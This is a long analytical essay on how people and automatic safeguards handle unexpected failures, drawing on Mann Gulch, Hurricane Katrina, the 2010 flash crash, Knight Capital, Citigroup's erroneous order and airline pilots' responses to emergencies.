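The responses to the Pentagon attack and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing are the usual examples of incident command at its best. The Oklahoma Department of Civil Emergency Management, which took part in the bombing response, called the bombing "ultimate proof that the Incident Command System works". But conditions were favourable in both cases. Oklahoma City was largely unaffected outside a security perimeter of about 20 blocks, so hospitals could treat the injured and crews could reach the site. At the Pentagon, the airliner hit a newly renovated section that held 850 workers instead of the usual 5,000 or so. Most of the victims in both places died at once, so no response could have saved them.

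Good judgment also helped. In Oklahoma City the fire chief, the police chief, the mayor and the senior FBI agent quickly agreed that the fire chief would command the rescue while the FBI ran the criminal investigation. At the Pentagon, Schwartz began as sole commander because events were moving too fast for joint decisions, then began moving to a unified command at a meeting that evening. He brought in officers from other fire departments and gave FEMA, the federal disaster agency, a place in his command post, although local commanders often tried to keep it out. Even so, both responses struggled with people from outside the system. Volunteers and lorryloads of donated supplies overwhelmed the organisers in Oklahoma City, and some medical volunteers tried to set up their own treatment area.

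Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, a year after the US government made incident command the national standard. By 7 p.m. on the Saturday before landfall, the National Weather Service was warning that water could come over the levees of New Orleans. The storm made landfall at 6:10 on Monday morning, and more than 1,500 people died.

The levees began to give way on Monday morning, but the Department of Homeland Security and the White House didn't find out until early on Tuesday. The head of FEMA promised on Monday that 500 buses would arrive within hours to take people out of the city, but the evacuation of the Superdome, where thousands were sheltering, didn't begin until Thursday. The federal coordinating officer, Homeland Security's representative and the general in charge of active-duty troops ran three separate operations. Moynihan blames unclear authority and a lack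 of training in the new rules for much of this confusion.

The flood also disabled the means of responding to it, as the fire at Browns Ferry disabled the reactor's emergency cooling. Local responders became victims, and the water ruined police cars and emergency centres. The affected states lost more than three million telephone lines. New Orleans had parked its buses in places that hadn't flooded in earlier storms, but this time the buses flooded. New York could replace its operations centre because the rest of the city still worked, whereas Katrina damaged 92,000 square miles.

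Some of the response to Katrina was still impressive. More than a million people left the area around New Orleans in about 40 hours, and FEMA sent over three times as many lorries of water, ice and food as it had for all the hurricanes of 2004. Moynihan thinks the size of the disaster did more harm than human error. Even so, Katrina counts against the view that people respond to failures better than they predict them, because the response was poor despite good warning. But a flooded city was hardly a new kind of failure, so Katrina is weaker evidence of how well people cope with real surprises.

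### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed near a small fire in Mann Gulch, Montana. Their radio broke when its parachute failed to open. A ranger who had been fighting the fire alone joined them, making sixteen. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) recounts what happened next and tries to explain why a trained crew stopped functioning as a group.

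At about 5:40 p.m. the foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading the men down the gulch towards the river when he saw that the fire had jumped across the gulch and was burning 200 yards ahead. He turned them round, and they climbed towards the ridge through dry grass on a slope of about 37 degrees. Flames 30 feet high followed at around seven miles an hour. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. He then lit a fire in the grass in front of them and told them to lie down in the area it had burned.

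None of the men followed Dodge, who lay in the ashes and survived because the main fire had nothing left to burn there. Two others, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, reached safety through a crevice in the ridge. The other thirteen died. The official inquiry concluded that they would have lived if they had followed Dodge.

Weick says nobody knows how Dodge thought of the escape fire. People had used such fires on the prairie, but there is no evidence that Dodge knew this, and most of his experience was in forests, where the method doesn't work. He did know that a fire needs fuel. He had also served longest of anyone on the crew, so he probably knew the Forest Service's four emergency guidelines best: start a backfire, get to a ridge where the fuel is thinner, turn into the fire and work through it, and don't let the fire choose where it hits you. Weick argues that the escape fire, "if we stretch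 a bit", fits all four. On this reading, Dodge combined rules he already knew, much as the engineers in New York combined standard calculations.

Dodge's crew thought they were fighting a "10:00 fire", one they could control by ten the next morning, because they had fought almost nothing but small fires. They hardly knew Dodge, and they had barely talked to each other during the flight or on the ground. Weick suggests that when Dodge told them to drop their tools, he took away the last sign that they were still a firefighting crew with a leader. Lighting another fire then looked like madness to them, and they ran. Under severe pressure, people tend to fall back on their most practised reactions.

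Weick recommends making improvisation part of the job, so that people get used to building solutions from whatever is at hand. He also recommends that crew members learn each other's roles well enough to take them over, and that they build enough trust to act on a strange order. Practice at improvising can help the person who has the idea, but learning other roles and building trust mainly help the people who have to accept it. At Mann Gulch, one of the sixteen men improvised an escape fire, but it saved only him. Training in escape fires later became standard, so that future crews wouldn't have to improvise them.

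In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) take up Weick's argument in a study of an Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters in 2013. They argue that the crew kept having to act on new changes in the fire and so had no chance to work out what was going on. So acting quickly and adaptively isn't enough if each action responds only to the latest change.

### How do experts decide so quickly?

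Gary Klein, the psychologist who proposed the premortem, interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s about their hardest decisions. Most said they had simply known what to do, though he had expected them to compare at least two options. He developed the recognition-primed decision model to explain how they knew.

According to the model, an expert first recognises a situation as an example of a familiar type. She then knows which details to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what usually works. Next, she imagines carrying out the usual action. If she sees no problem, she acts. Otherwise, she changes the action or considers the next one, until she finds one that is good enough. She is fast because she doesn't rank all the options.

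The model implies that expert improvisers lose part of their advantage in a truly new failure, because their speed comes from having seen similar situations. Their experience may even do harm, because a novel failure that looks familiar will bring to mind the wrong action. The crew at Mann Gulch thought they were facing a 10:00 fire, one they could control by 10:00 the next morning, and the operators at Three Mile Island treated a reactor that was losing water as one that had too much.

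Experience can still help, because an expert also notices when her expectations fail. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a fire lieutenant and his men were spraying water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond to the water as expected, and the living room was too hot for such a quiet fire. The lieutenant didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He had noticed that the situation didn't fit his expectations and chosen a move that was safe whatever the cause, rather than devising a clever solution to a new problem.

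Retreating seems to be the most dependable thing experts can do in a novel failure, but they need somewhere to retreat to. The lieutenant could leave through the front door, and the engineer in the server example can cut off the agent's access. The men at Mann Gulch had nowhere to go until Dodge lit his escape fire.

Mendonça and Fiedrich, in *Design for Improvisation in Computer-Based Emergency Response Systems*, divide improvisation into two stages that correspond to these examples. Responders must first realise that no plan applies, or that the right plan can't be carried out. Then they have to put together a new response and carry it out with little time to check it. They can go wrong in the first stage by sticking to a plan that doesn't fit or by abandoning one that does. Time pressure and danger make the first mistake more likely because they make people less inclined to improvise.

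The second stage can be as simple as substituting one resource for another, such as a school bus for ambulances in a mass evacuation. More inventively, responders may find a new use for something, such as using fire trucks as showers after a chemical leak. Mendonça and Fiedrich argue that exercises should train people for both stages, since learning more standard procedures doesn't teach anyone to recognise a situation those procedures don't cover. Some organisations already do something similar. *Time out*, a study of how fire crews, SWAT teams and emergency surgical units prepare, found that their employers both encourage and discourage improvisation, and teach a flexible "roadmap" for the work.

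### Why improvisation is hard to measure

Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Weick took his facts from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and Maclean only began collecting documents 27 years after the fire, when Dodge had been dead for more than two decades. Maclean took Sallee and Rumsey back to the gulch, and checks against physical traces showed that they remembered events before they reached safety less accurately than events afterwards. An official had also persuaded both men in 1951 to change their testimony about when key events happened. The official time of the deaths, 5:56 p.m., comes from one victim's melted watch, while another watch read 5:42. The times and distances needed to judge Dodge's choices are therefore uncertain.

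The selection of cases is a bigger problem. A daring improvisation that works becomes famous, while one that fails often looks like a mistake or a breach of procedure. If ten crews light an escape fire and nine die, researchers may hear from only the tenth. Mendonça and Fiedrich point out that responders may also be reluctant to explain their reasoning when they could be liable for the results. In *Evaluation of work-as-done in information management of multidisciplinary incident management teams*, Son, Sasangohar and colleagues (2020) similarly complain that methods for assessing resilience in emergencies rely heavily on self-reports. They instead recorded teams' conversations and actions during two realistic exercises.

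Even a perfect record would show only the option the responders chose. Comparing options requires several groups to face the same emergency, which is possible only in a simulation. Mendonça, Hu and Gu, in *Cognitive-level Support for Improvisation in Emergency Response*, based one on a real fire on a cargo ship that also spilled oil. Each group has a coordinator and representatives of the police, fire service, medical service and chemical advisers. They send resources to the ship to meet goals such as controlling the fire or rescuing trapped people, and the program calculates how well they do.

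The experimenters can vary how much of the information every member can see, how fast the simulated clock runs, and how severe the emergency is. They can also make the planned resources unavailable, so the group has to find substitutes. This design could show whether time pressure makes groups improvise worse or just less often, which case histories can't show. But the programmers had to decide in advance which substitutes would work, so a group that thought of something else would get no credit.

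The same line of research led to a computer program that improvises. Mendonça and Wallace (2007), in *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management*, drew on studies of jazz, in which musicians compose and perform at almost the same time, and turned their theory into code. The version that Mendonça and colleagues describe starts with a planned action and its goal. If the plan is to send a particular fire engine to the ship but that engine is busy, the program looks for the most similar resource that serves the same goal, comparing its type, the service it belongs to and its location. It then checks that a driver is available and proposes the new action.

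Mendonça and colleagues conclude that a computer can support improvisation, though for now only in simulated emergencies such as training exercises. Their program covers part of the second stage and leaves people to decide when to depart from the plan. It searches for substitutes only within the same category of resource (vehicles, boats, equipment or personnel), so it could replace an ambulance with a bus but could not replace portable showers with a fire truck.

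## What do flash crashes show about failures faster than people can act?

Wagner Dodge had a few minutes to think of his escape fire. In electronic markets, where programs place most of the orders, a failure can do much of its damage before anyone has read the first warning. A flash crash is an extremely fast fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes. Trading firms have also made mistakes that spread almost as quickly. Exchanges record the time of every order and regulators investigate the worst cases, so we can separate what the automatic stops did from what people did.

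### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors were worried about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself against further falls. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The index stood at roughly 1,100, so the order was worth about $4.1 billion.

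Staff at the two American regulators of these markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares, spent nearly five months reconstructing the afternoon. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains their preliminary findings from May and their final report of 30 September, which is the standard account.

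According to the final report, the company left the sale to a single program. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time, and it finished the sale in 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours over a sale of similar size, using traders who entered orders by hand and several programs that took account of price and time.

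A program that sells a fixed share of recent volume slows down when few people are trading, which seems cautious. But it also speeds up when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, because that raises volume too. For example, if the share is 9% and 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the buyers hurry to resell them and volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

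After 2:41, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much at once, began to resell E-mini contracts they had bought. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. By then, the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

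By then a small sale could move the price a long way. Duffy (2010), head of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the US Senate that the price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

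The exchange had designed this pause to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The pause begins when these orders would lead to trades outside a range the exchange has set (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange does not execute them.

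When trading resumed, the gap between buy and sell offers was back to a quarter of a point, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, but there were now enough buyers. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to find out what is going on, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting buy orders collect before anyone could sell again. The lowest price of the day came just before the pause, which suggests the pause worked, though some falls steep enough to trigger one would have reversed anyway.

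CME Group (2010) later urged regulators to require similar pauses in every market. CME owned the exchange where the pause seemed to have worked, so it had an interest in making this argument, but what happened to individual shares after the pause supports it.

### Did human caution make the second collapse worse?

The five-second pause applied only to the futures. American stock exchanges also had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020). At its lowest the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, so trading in shares continued.

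Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused themselves when prices moved too far. Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to switch them back on. They told the regulators they had wondered whether the prices were real or a fault in the data, how much they had already lost, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened and they hadn't heard about it yet. A significant number of firms withdrew completely, while others offered worse prices or smaller quantities. Some traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of their usual shares.

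With those firms gone, orders to sell were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy at a cent or so that firms posted to meet their obligation to quote a price, never expecting anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, worth around $40, briefly traded at one cent. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

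Human caution probably deepened this second collapse, although the programs had withdrawn first. Each decision to stay out was reasonable. The fire lieutenant who ordered his men out of the burning house also retreated without knowing the cause, and it saved their lives. But a fire doesn't get worse because firefighters leave a room, whereas a market can get worse when traders leave, because it consists of the people willing to trade in it. The futures exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody could sell while the buyers were away. In shares, firms stopped buying one at a time while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Nobody can say how far prices would have fallen if every firm had come straight back, because there is no comparable market in which they did.

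People also ended the collapse. Prices recovered as traders checked their data and returned, and by 3:00 most shares were trading at sensible levels again. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, so the worst damage affected a small part of the market.

That evening the exchanges had to decide which trades to cancel. Their rules for "clearly erroneous" trades left room for judgment, and they agreed on a cut-off of 60%, so someone who had bought at 65% below the earlier price lost a bargain that a buyer at 55% below kept.

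The firms had worried about this at 2:45. Suppose a trader buys a $40 share for $10 and resells it for $38. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, he has sold a share he doesn't own and must buy another for $40. He loses $2 for buying, which is what the market most needed. A decision improvised that evening may be fair, but traders who can't predict it have a reason to stay out of the market in the afternoon. Clear cancellation rules, written beforehand, would have made it easier for them to respond.

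### What caused the crash?

Not everyone accepts the regulators' account, which begins with the mutual fund's sale. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the press had identified the company as Waddell & Reed, which denied that its trades were disruptive. Euromoney's *Securities trading* found several market participants who also doubted that the sale was the cause.

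The regulators' figures give some support to both sides. By the time of the pause, the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts, and it sold the rest while the price was rising. But in those 13 minutes, investors who were reducing their holdings, including the mutual fund, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those who were increasing theirs bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, buying and selling would have roughly balanced, at least arithmetically.

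Researchers have also argued about the role of high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile by how they responded to the selling. They found that the traders' programs behaved much as they did on other days. If so, there was no broken component to find in advance, because programs that had been harmless for months became harmful when a large seller met a shortage of buyers. In 2015 American prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

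Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have seen the crash coming. The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara said that their measure of one-sided trading had reached unusual levels more than an hour before. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later calculated that the measure peaked after the crash, and that it predicted volatility mainly because it rose with the amount of trading. So years later, experts with complete records could not agree on what had caused the crash or whether there had been a warning. The exchange's computers had stopped the fall in futures prices by pausing trading for five seconds, which did not require knowing the cause or having a warning.

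### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in American-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

One of Knight's programs divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when it had filled a customer's order and should stop. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

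In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on only seven of Knight's eight servers. Knight's rules didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake. On the eighth server, the switch now turned on the old Power Peg function, which had no working check to make it stop.

None of these decisions was dangerous by itself, and it would have been hard to predict all of them together. But Knight did get a warning that morning. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The e-mails look more obvious in hindsight than they were, since the recipients had no reason to pick them out. Even so, Knight had 89 minutes before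 the market opened at 9:30 in which it could have repaired the fault at almost no cost, but it didn't know it had a problem.

After the market opened, 212 small customer orders reached the faulty code. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

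Senior staff quickly noticed something was wrong because they saw positions building up at the opening. But their monitoring screen gave no alarms, didn't show each account's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account they were watching also combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which returned those servers to the previous version. That version contained the fault, so the change spread it to them as well. Going back to the previous version is the usual remedy when new software misbehaves, and it is usually right. The technicians had evidently mistaken an unfamiliar problem for a familiar one, as experts who rely on recognition are liable to do.

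Knight's technicians could have disconnected the system first and looked for the cause afterwards, like the engineer who cuts off the server agent's access. Knight had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Such guidance matters because disconnecting would have meant turning away customers, and a technician who isn't sure what is wrong may be reluctant to do that without permission.

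An automatic stop could have spared the technicians that decision. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded preset financial limits. The SEC didn't know about Power Peg, but it had anticipated that a broker's system might send orders it shouldn't. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades were collecting, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the $6.65 billion of positions built up at an even rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have tripped within the first second.

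Knight had reviewed its safeguards in 2011 and decided that they satisfied the rule. The reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. Like the students with the pruned chart, they didn't notice what was missing. Knight had another chance to notice that October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that mistake but didn't consider other ways it could send bad orders. SEC (2013) announced the $12 million settlement as its first case under the 2010 rule.

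### How the pauses of 2015 got in the way

After the flash crash, regulators wanted a pause for individual shares like the one that had worked for futures. The SEC told Congress that within two weeks the exchanges had proposed five-minute pauses for large companies' shares that moved too sharply. In 2012 the exchanges began to replace these with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a security's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

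Regulators also tightened the rule for halting trading across the whole market. Under the current version, described in Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020), a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025) includes the claim that the 22% fall of October 1987 "can't happen" again, because trading would stop at 20%. The rule prevents such a fall only within a single day, since investors who still wanted to sell could do so the next morning.

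The new pauses had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when prices opened sharply lower after falls around the world. They stopped trading 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those pauses affected just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products were funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves.

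An exchange-traded fund normally trades close to the value of its holdings, because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper, the fund or its holdings, and sell the other. To do this, they need to know both prices. But nearly half of the shares that the funds held didn't start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange, where other safeguards against a disorderly opening caused delays. Without those prices, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth. Some funds sold at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, as the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

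The pauses then slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60% of them stopped securities that were rising from their lows. This happened because the bands are based on recent prices. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $100 a unit, but panic selling has brought its average price over the last five minutes down to $75. With a 10% band, nobody may pay more than $82.50. A buyer who knows what the fund is worth and offers $98 helps to set off another pause. The rule's designers had anticipated prices that move too fast, but the bands limit a rapid recovery as well as a rapid fall.

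The safeguards did not cause everything that went wrong that morning, though. One large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung violently, even though all of Nasdaq's shares had opened on schedule. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

Critics also worry that a halt can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt, because investors who know that trading will stop at a certain level may rush to sell before the price reaches it. Fortune reported this objection in March 2020, when the coronavirus set off several market-wide halts in the United States. It also quoted a source at a European exchange who thought that pauses in single shares had worked well, but that stopping the whole market could add to the uncertainty. The events of August 2015 suggest otherwise, because pausing securities one by one made it harder for traders to make the price comparisons they needed.

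The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* provides some evidence from trading halts on the London Stock Exchange. High-frequency firms kept their holdings close to zero shortly before a halt, so they had little left to sell, but they also absorbed little of other people's selling. During a halt, hardly anyone moved to other British exchanges, although the law allowed it. Halting one exchange therefore contained the trading, at least in the conditions the FCA studied.

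### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares in many companies at once. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created an order for $444 billion. Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs* notes that it was a bank holiday in Britain, but other European exchanges were open.

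Citigroup had foreseen that traders would make typing errors. Its software showed a pop-up with hundreds of warnings, but the trader had to scroll down to see most of them. Better Regulation explains that poor design allowed the trader to override the pop-up. Other controls automatically blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to a selling program. The bank's staff were slow to pass on the alerts that followed. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later.

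Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) added £33.9 million, partly for breaking a rule that requires effective risk controls on algorithmic trading. Citigroup's controls stopped 57% of the mistaken $444 billion order, but the remainder was still more than 3,000 times the intended order. The FCA criticised the lack of a "hard block", a control that would have rejected the whole order whatever the trader clicked.

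Citigroup's losses were limited mainly because its selling program was designed to spread orders over the rest of the day. The program had sold less than 1% of what it received when the trader stepped in. The mutual fund's program in 2010 sped up as the market became more frantic, whereas Citigroup's happened to leave a person enough time to notice the mistake and undo it. A limit on speed can therefore partly substitute for an automatic stop, even if nobody added it for safety.

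### What a stop has to anticipate

| Event | What someone had foreseen | What stopped automatically | What people did | How long they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010, futures | Chains of stop-loss orders | All trading in the contract, for five seconds | Very little before trading resumed | 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the pause |
| 6 May 2010, shares | A 10% fall in the Dow; extreme prices at individual firms | Many firms' own programs, but not the market | Decided whether to return, traded by hand, and chose which trades to cancel | About 15 minutes, then the evening for cancellations |
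| Knight Capital, 2012 | Runaway orders, by the SEC | Nothing | Removed working code and spread the fault | 89 minutes before trading opened, then 45 minutes of losses |
| 24 August 2015 | Sudden moves in single securities | Individual securities, 1,278 times | Tried to value funds without all the prices they needed | Five minutes or more per pause |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Typing errors and oversized orders | $255 billion of a $444 billion order | Cancelled the order | About 15 minutes |

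People had minutes in every case, but only one person, at Citigroup, quickly did the right thing, and that person had made the mistake and knew what it was. Knight's technicians had 45 minutes, three times as long, but didn't know the cause. That was long enough to disconnect the system, though not necessarily to work out what was wrong with it, so speed alone doesn't explain why people struggled.

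Like the server company's limit on deletions, the automatic stops acted without anyone knowing the cause, but someone had to decide beforehand what to measure, what level should trigger a stop, how widely to stop activity and how to restart it. For the futures pause, all four choices were about right. In shares that afternoon, the market-wide limit was slightly too high and the firms' own pauses covered too little. In 2015, most of the trouble came from how trading restarted. Knight had chosen a sensible limit but had not connected it, so the limit could not stop the firm's trading.

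How sensitive a stop should be depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose that shutting down Knight's order system unnecessarily would have cost the firm $1 million in lost business. A stop that prevented the $460 million loss would still have paid for itself after several hundred false alarms. The calculation is less favourable for a whole market, because halting trading in a share affects everyone who relies on its price.

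## When do human crews handle an emergency better than automation?

Knight Capital's technicians had no procedure for a runaway order system. Airline pilots are a fairer test of what people can add, because they practise emergencies in simulators and work with automation on every flight. NASA researchers estimate that pilots intervene successfully about 157,000 times for every accident attributed to human error.

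### Where the 157,000 comes from

Studies implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and some companies conclude that flying would be safer without pilots, as Uber argued about air taxis in 2016. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, object that the industry studies the few flights that go wrong and collects almost no data on what pilots do on the others. The estimate is meant to show how much this leaves out.

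Barshi (2025) estimates in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?* that for every accident involving human error, pilots manage a malfunction on about 157,400 flights that end safely. From 2007 to 2016, jets made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. Pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which comes to about 48.8 million of the flights that ended safely, or roughly 157,400 for each of the 310 accidents.

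| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 |

These four numbers don't show that pilots make flights safer or more dangerous, because "intervention" means managing a malfunction in one column and making a mistake in the other. Comparing the rows would also make pilots look dangerous, since flights with human intervention (the top row) had about 6.4 accidents per million, 16 times the rate of 0.4 for flights without it (the bottom row).

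A fairer ratio would compare the malfunctions that crews handled with those that ended in accidents. The 20% figure comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which advised American regulators in 2013. The group also reviewed 26 accidents and found that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of them. If the same share applied to all 388 accidents, about 58 would have involved malfunctions, or one for every 840,000 flights on which a crew managed a malfunction. This ratio would reflect even better on pilots, but 26 accidents are too few for a reliable percentage.

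The working group's 20% figure comes from observers who sat in cockpits on ordinary flights and noted anything that added to the risk, so the malfunctions it counts were not necessarily dangerous. According to the group, pilots regularly manage such malfunctions with procedures and checklists written for the purpose. It describes cases with no checklist, or with several simultaneous failures that call for several checklists, as rare.

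Nobody knows how many of the malfunctions would have caused accidents if the crews had done nothing. If one in a thousand would have, pilots prevented about 48,800 accidents in ten years, or 157 for each one attributed to human error. If it was one in a million, they prevented only 49, far fewer than the 310 attributed to human error. The two totals would be equal at about one in 157,000. The actual rate is probably much higher than that, because airliners are designed on the assumption that somebody will deal with malfunctions. For the same reason, the estimate can't show that pilots do better than automation would. The designers of an airliner without pilots would have to automate the checklists, and nobody has compared that automation with pilots.

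*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the American pilots' union ALPA, calls the calculation a "thought exercise", which seems right. Barshi considers it conservative and offers a larger ratio of 628,865 to one, reasoning that people contribute to every safe flight and every accident. But that ratio is only the number of safe flights per accident, so a fully automated fleet with the same accident record would have the same ratio.

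There is better evidence that pilots constantly adjust to small changes. The working group found that only one flight in ten finishes as originally planned and entered into the flight computer. NASA's surveys of two groups of airline pilots, reported by Billman, Hobbs and colleagues in *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, likewise showed that relatively few flights went exactly to plan. But most of these adjustments are routine, so they provide little evidence of how pilots cope with something new.

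### When the checklist runs out

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a classification of emergencies from a 1979 study of military pilots. In a predictable emergency, the signs point clearly to one malfunction, and the pilot carries out a memorised response. A partly predictable emergency might involve ambiguous signs or several malfunctions, so the pilot has to judge which procedures apply. In an unpredictable emergency, no procedure fits and the signs may mislead, so the pilot has to combine knowledge of different systems and adapt old solutions to a new problem.

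In 2005, a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth allowed data from a sensor already known to be faulty to reach the autopilot and the main flight computer. The crew recovered from the resulting upset, although the aircraft's manuals didn't tell them how to assess it or what to do about it.

Such cases may be getting more common. People the working group interviewed worried that modern aircraft systems are so interconnected that manufacturers can't test every combination of failures or write a procedure for each. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that as the number of possible states of an aircraft grows, "if this, then that" checklists cover a smaller share of them. Automation has the same difficulty if its designers must specify its responses in advance, so the difficulty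 isn't by itself a reason to prefer human crews.

Pilots' own reports of emergencies are much less favorable to crews than the NASA estimate. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Burian and Barshi, who examined 107 reports that pilots had filed about abnormal events and emergencies. Crews handled the situation well in only 25 of them. They generally did well in situations they had trained for, but were often poorly prepared for the ones they met. Pilots are probably more likely to file a report when something has gone badly, so crews in general may do better than this.

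Chandra and colleagues also examined 20 more recent reports in detail. Crews had trouble diagnosing the malfunction in about half of them. In one case, several instruments and controls failed as soon as the crew switched on the anti-ice system. The crew flew by hand while they consulted the handbook and the airline's maintenance staff, but they couldn't find a cause or a fix, so they diverted to another airport. In another case, a Boeing 737 crew had a series of intermittent faults that the handbook didn't cover, and they returned to their departure airport.

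Neither crew worked out what was wrong, but both chose a safe way out, as Klein's fire lieutenant did. Chandra and colleagues found that pilots struggle to decide when to stop troubleshooting and start planning a diversion. Knight's technicians faced a very similar decision.

### How much does surprise matter?

In a simulator study published in 2013, Steve Casner of NASA and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots the same emergencies with and without warning. The emergencies were a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 pilots responded correctly when these came as they did in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the researchers presented the emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. They were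 also slower to respond, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*. Casner and his colleagues concluded that pilots need practice at recognising an emergency in its various forms, because in standard drills they know in advance what is coming.

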